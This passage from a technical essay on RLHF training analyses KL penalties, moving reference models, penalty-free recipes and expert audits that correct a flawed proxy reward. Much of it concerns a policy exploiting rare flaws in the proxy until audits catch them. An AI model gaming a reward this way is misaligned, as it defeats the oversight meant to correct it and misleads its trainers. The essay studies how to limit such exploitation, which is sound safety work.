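Replacing the reference can also preserve a flaw. If the flaw still appears in 5% of the policy's outputs when the reference is replaced, that rate becomes the baseline for the KL penalty. An audit that finds no flaws is weak evidence that they are gone, since an expert who reads 100 outputs has a 37% chance of seeing no examples of a flaw that occurs in 1% of the policy's outputs.

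The larger drawback is cumulative drift. In the normal model, a 6-nat target lets the average reward rise by 3.46 standard deviations before each replacement of the reference model. After three periods, the policy is 10.4 standard deviations and 54 nats from the original model, although the KL reading never exceeded 6. A sudden replacement also resets the KL reading to zero, so an adaptive controller would cut β as it does at the start of a run. The controller should therefore pause until the reading has recovered.

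Zhou avoids the sudden reset by moving the reference continuously. During test-time training, the reference is a running average that keeps 99% of its old value at each step and takes 1% from the current policy. After a lasting change in the policy, the reference covers half the distance to the new policy in 69 steps and 95% in about 300. The supplement also limits the KL from the frozen supervised model to 0.2 nats per token, which would stop small steps from adding up indefinitely.

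Removing the moving reference made the gradients noisier in Zhou's experiments. This is the only direct evidence here for using a moving reference, and the rewards in those experiments came from votes among the model's own answers, not from experts. A moving reference follows any lasting change, whether or not an expert approved it, so for audits it would be safer to replace the reference only after an expert has reviewed the policy.

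### Training without a penalty

Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Lambert also worked on TMax, a recipe for agents that operate a computer terminal. A small penalty made TMax's training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets β to zero.

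These teams still restrain the policy, but against drift between generation and training. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, and the policy may have changed by the time its attempt reaches the training program. The generation and training software can also calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In TMax, instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. Newer methods therefore ignore tokens whose probabilities differ too much between generation and training.

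For expert audits, dropping the penalty removes every failure that involves β, but its replacement could cause another. An expert may need hours to judge an output, and by then the policy may have changed so much that the program discards many of the output's tokens, along with any corrections attached to them, however large. Scoring the output under the current policy would not help, because the mismatch comes from changes in the policy since it generated the output.

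The case for a penalty is stronger when the reward comes from a learned model. Lambert notes that rewards from automatic checks are much less prone to over-optimisation, and cites a 7-billion-parameter model that trained healthily with β at zero for about a million episodes. Ziegler and colleagues, by contrast, used a sentiment classifier as the reward, and their policy produced gibberish when trained without the penalty.

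Tang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove that the average error of a reward model on the policy's outputs is at most its root-mean-square error on its own training data, multiplied by

C = √(1 + χ²)

χ² is a divergence that, like Rényi divergence, gives extra weight to outputs that have become much more common. If the reward model trained on outputs from the reference policy, and the policy differs from the reference as one bell curve differs from a shifted copy, C equals exp(KL). An error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could then grow to 0.27 at 1 nat. At 6 nats the bound is 40, which is no information at all on that scale. The theorem supports limiting drift but can't justify a target of 6.

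The penalty is still needed alongside audits, because audits are slow to find rare flaws. Until an expert sees a flaw, only the penalty limits what the policy can gain from it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a penalty improved true quality no more than stopping early did, but stopping early would also give the expert less to correct.

### Making the spike smaller

All the changes so far leave the correction as a rare, huge reward. The next table lists changes to the audit instead, using the earlier example where 5% of outputs have a flaw and the proxy gives them 1 point too many. The last column shows how much of this undeserved reward the audits still cancel, on average, when the program whitens one value per output.

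| Change | Reward of a caught flaw | Audits per batch | Batches that catch a flaw | Correction left after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (batch of 256, 1% audited) | −99 | 2.6 | 12% | 17% |
| batch of 1,024 | −99 | 10 | 40% | 38% |
| batch of 4,096 | −99 | 41 | 87% | 75% |
| 5% audited | −19 | 13 | 47% | 70% |
| 20% audited | −4 | 51 | 92% | 98% |
| proxy error of 0.5 | −49.5 | 2.6 | 12% | 32% |
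| proxy error of 0.1 | −9.9 | 2.6 | 12% | 85% |

Larger batches reduce a spike's effect on the average reward, though the spike itself stays the same size. A reward of −99 lowers the average of 256 outputs by 0.39 and the average of 4,096 by 0.024. The standard deviation also varies less from batch to batch, so whitening comes closer to dividing everything by a constant. The expert's total workload stays the same for a given number of outputs. The drawback is fewer updates, since a run of two million outputs has about 490 batches instead of 7,800.

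An adaptive controller should have a longer horizon when batches are large. With 4,096 outputs per batch and a horizon of 10,000, the gain is 0.41, close to the level at which the model's swings grow. A horizon of 160,000 would restore the gain of 0.0256 that early versions of TRL had.

Raising the audit rate from 1% to 5% gives the expert five times as much work and cancels slightly less of the undeserved reward than the 4,096-output batch does. However, it doesn't require fewer updates, and it lowers the variance of the correction for a flawed output from 99 to 19.

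Halving the proxy's error cuts the variance to a quarter. The expert's verdicts can train the reward model as well as correct individual rewards. However, the program must score each output before the expert's verdict on that output enters the training. Otherwise, the proxy's score depends on the coin flip, and the corrected reward is no longer right on average.

Auditing some outputs with higher probability than others makes better use of the expert's time. The audited reward stays correct on average as long as the program divides each correction by that output's audit probability. For a fixed number of audits, the variance is lowest when this probability is proportional to the proxy's root-mean-square error for that output.

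Suppose an inexpensive detector flags 10% of outputs, and these contain four-fifths of the flaws. If experts can audit 1% of all outputs, the best allocation is to audit 4% of the flagged outputs and 0.67% of the rest. Compared with auditing every output at the same 1% rate, this halves the average variance of the correction and catches 3.3 times as many flaws. A flaw caught in a flagged output gets −24, while one caught in an unflagged output gets −149. Whitening and clipping would therefore weaken the correction most for the flaws that only the expert can find.
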